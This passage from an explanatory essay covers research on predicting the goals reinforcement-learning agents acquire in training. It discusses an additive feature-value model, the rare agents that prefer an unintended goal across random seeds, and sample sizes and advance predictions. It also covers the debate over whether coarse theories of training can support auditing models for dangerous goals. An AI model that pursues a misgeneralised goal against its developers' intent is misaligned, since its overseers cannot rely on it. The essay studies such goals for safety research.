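It also shows how an old goal can outlast new training. Suppose all features are equally salient, and an agent first learns to reach a red cross. Red and cross each gain a value of 0.5. The agent then trains on a black cross, which is already worth 0.5 because of its shape, so black and cross each gain half of the remaining 0.5. The final values are 0.5 for red, 0.25 for black and 0.75 for cross. The agent should therefore prefer a red cross, worth 1.25, to the black cross it trained on last, worth 1.

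Brown and Young saw similar patterns in their agents. Values from the first stage persisted, features shared by both goals grew stronger, and existing values inhibited new ones. They fitted one set of 57 numbers, most of them entries of S, to the behaviour of 298 agents. Numbers fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages. Of the studies discussed here, this one comes closest to predicting learned goals from a training history.

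A version of the model that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well. Order did affect preferences in these mazes, but most of the variation came from other differences between training histories. The saliencies are also fitted to the behaviour of trained agents, so the model can predict a new combination of familiar features but has no saliency for a feature that was absent from those agents. Saliencies fitted in one environment may not apply in another, since shape usually mattered more than colour in these mazes, while colour seemed to matter more in the original yellow-line experiment.

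The assumption that values can be added together may fail for goals with more structure. For example, the goal "obtain permission before spending money" depends on the order of two events, which a sum of separate values for permission and spending doesn't capture.

### Many runs and predictions made in advance

Agents trained with the same procedure can learn different goals. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the training levels, could change an agent's preference. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

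If such an agent appears once in 512 runs, researchers would need about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. Five runs without an exception are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an exception rate as high as 45%. The experiment with Alice and Bob used five seeds, enough to show that the effect is repeatable but not to rule out uncommon outcomes. Brown and Young trained one agent for each training history. The many related histories partly compensate for this, but they don't give an error rate for any single history.

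Developers of frontier models can't repeat a full training run hundreds of times. They could repeat fine-tuning runs or train many small models, but they would then need evidence that the rare outcomes occur as often at full scale.

Recording predictions in advance matters because goals are easy to rationalize afterwards. If an agent chooses the gem, we can say that colour is more salient, and if it chooses the line, we can say the same of shape. Testing on held-out training histories, as Brown and Young did, prevents much of this but not all of it, since they chose the form of their model partly because they had already found that a single score per object described the agents well.

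Existing methods allow a stricter test. Researchers could measure several cues separately, publish the predicted share of agents that will follow each cue when the cues conflict, and only then train a few hundred agents on all the cues together. They could also vary the brightness of the cues to test whether the blend of cues that agents follow changes as the theory predicts, and count the agents far from the average to see how often the prediction fails badly.

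### Whether coarse quantities can support safety work

Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to predict coarse aggregate statistics of training and to be accurate on average. They argue that the theory, like a map, must leave out detail to be useful. One of their stated aims is to provide "rigorous foundations for AI safety work". In their view, a technology that nobody can describe clearly is hard to regulate, and a theory that identifies the important variables would help with oversight and control.

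They also expect learning mechanics to support interpretability, which tries to find the internal mechanisms behind a network's behaviour. Interpretability researchers often assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, or that only a few features are active at once. A theory of training could show when these assumptions should hold and how the mechanisms form. In *learning mechanics*, an interview with Imbue, the AI company that supports Simon's research, Kunin compares AI development with civil engineering. A bridge designer chooses the structure directly, but AI developers choose only the conditions that produce a model, so they need to know how those choices affect the result.

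Simon and colleagues don't expect to read a model's goals directly from such a theory. They compare the study of goals to psychology and the theory of learning to physics, with interpretability as the biology that connects them. They think all three will probably be necessary. In the interview, Simon similarly says that quantum physics alone can hardly explain cognition, but that nobody can explain why neurons fire without atomic physics.

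Critics in AI safety accept that some theory of this kind is likely but doubt that it will give them what they need. They point out that learning mechanics has mostly explained phenomena that researchers already knew. Its clearest practical success is a set of rules for adjusting settings such as the learning rate as models grow, and critics think that experiments or simple toy models could have produced these rules too. More importantly, the programme doesn't try to recover the algorithm that a particular network has learned, so it can't be used to audit that network for a dangerous goal. On this view, knowing the overall statistics of training is like knowing how often neurons fire on average, which reveals little about what a brain is computing.

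Some critics think a theory of data is missing, because a model's behaviour in new situations must reflect structure shared with its training data. Others reply that this behaviour must also reflect the learner's biases, so a theory of data wouldn't be enough. Simon and colleagues agree that both are necessary. They acknowledge that understanding language models from first principles will take considerable time, and in the near term they hope for "local theories" of parts of the system, such as methods for tracing a model's output back to its training data.

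The two-cue example partly supports both sides. The 80% share is a coarse quantity that theory can calculate, and it would be useful to know before deployment. But someone first has to identify the cues and establish, through behavioural tests or interpretability, that one means "coin" and the other "right", because the equations don't supply that information.

Aiming for accuracy on average may be a more serious limitation for safety. A theory could correctly predict the preferences of 511 agents out of 512 and still be wrong about the one that matters. Physics has theories of rare events as well as averages, so this isn't a limit in principle. A theory of learned goals would have to predict how outcomes vary across random seeds, because we can learn little about a single agent from an average such as the equal blend predicted for the red and green channels.
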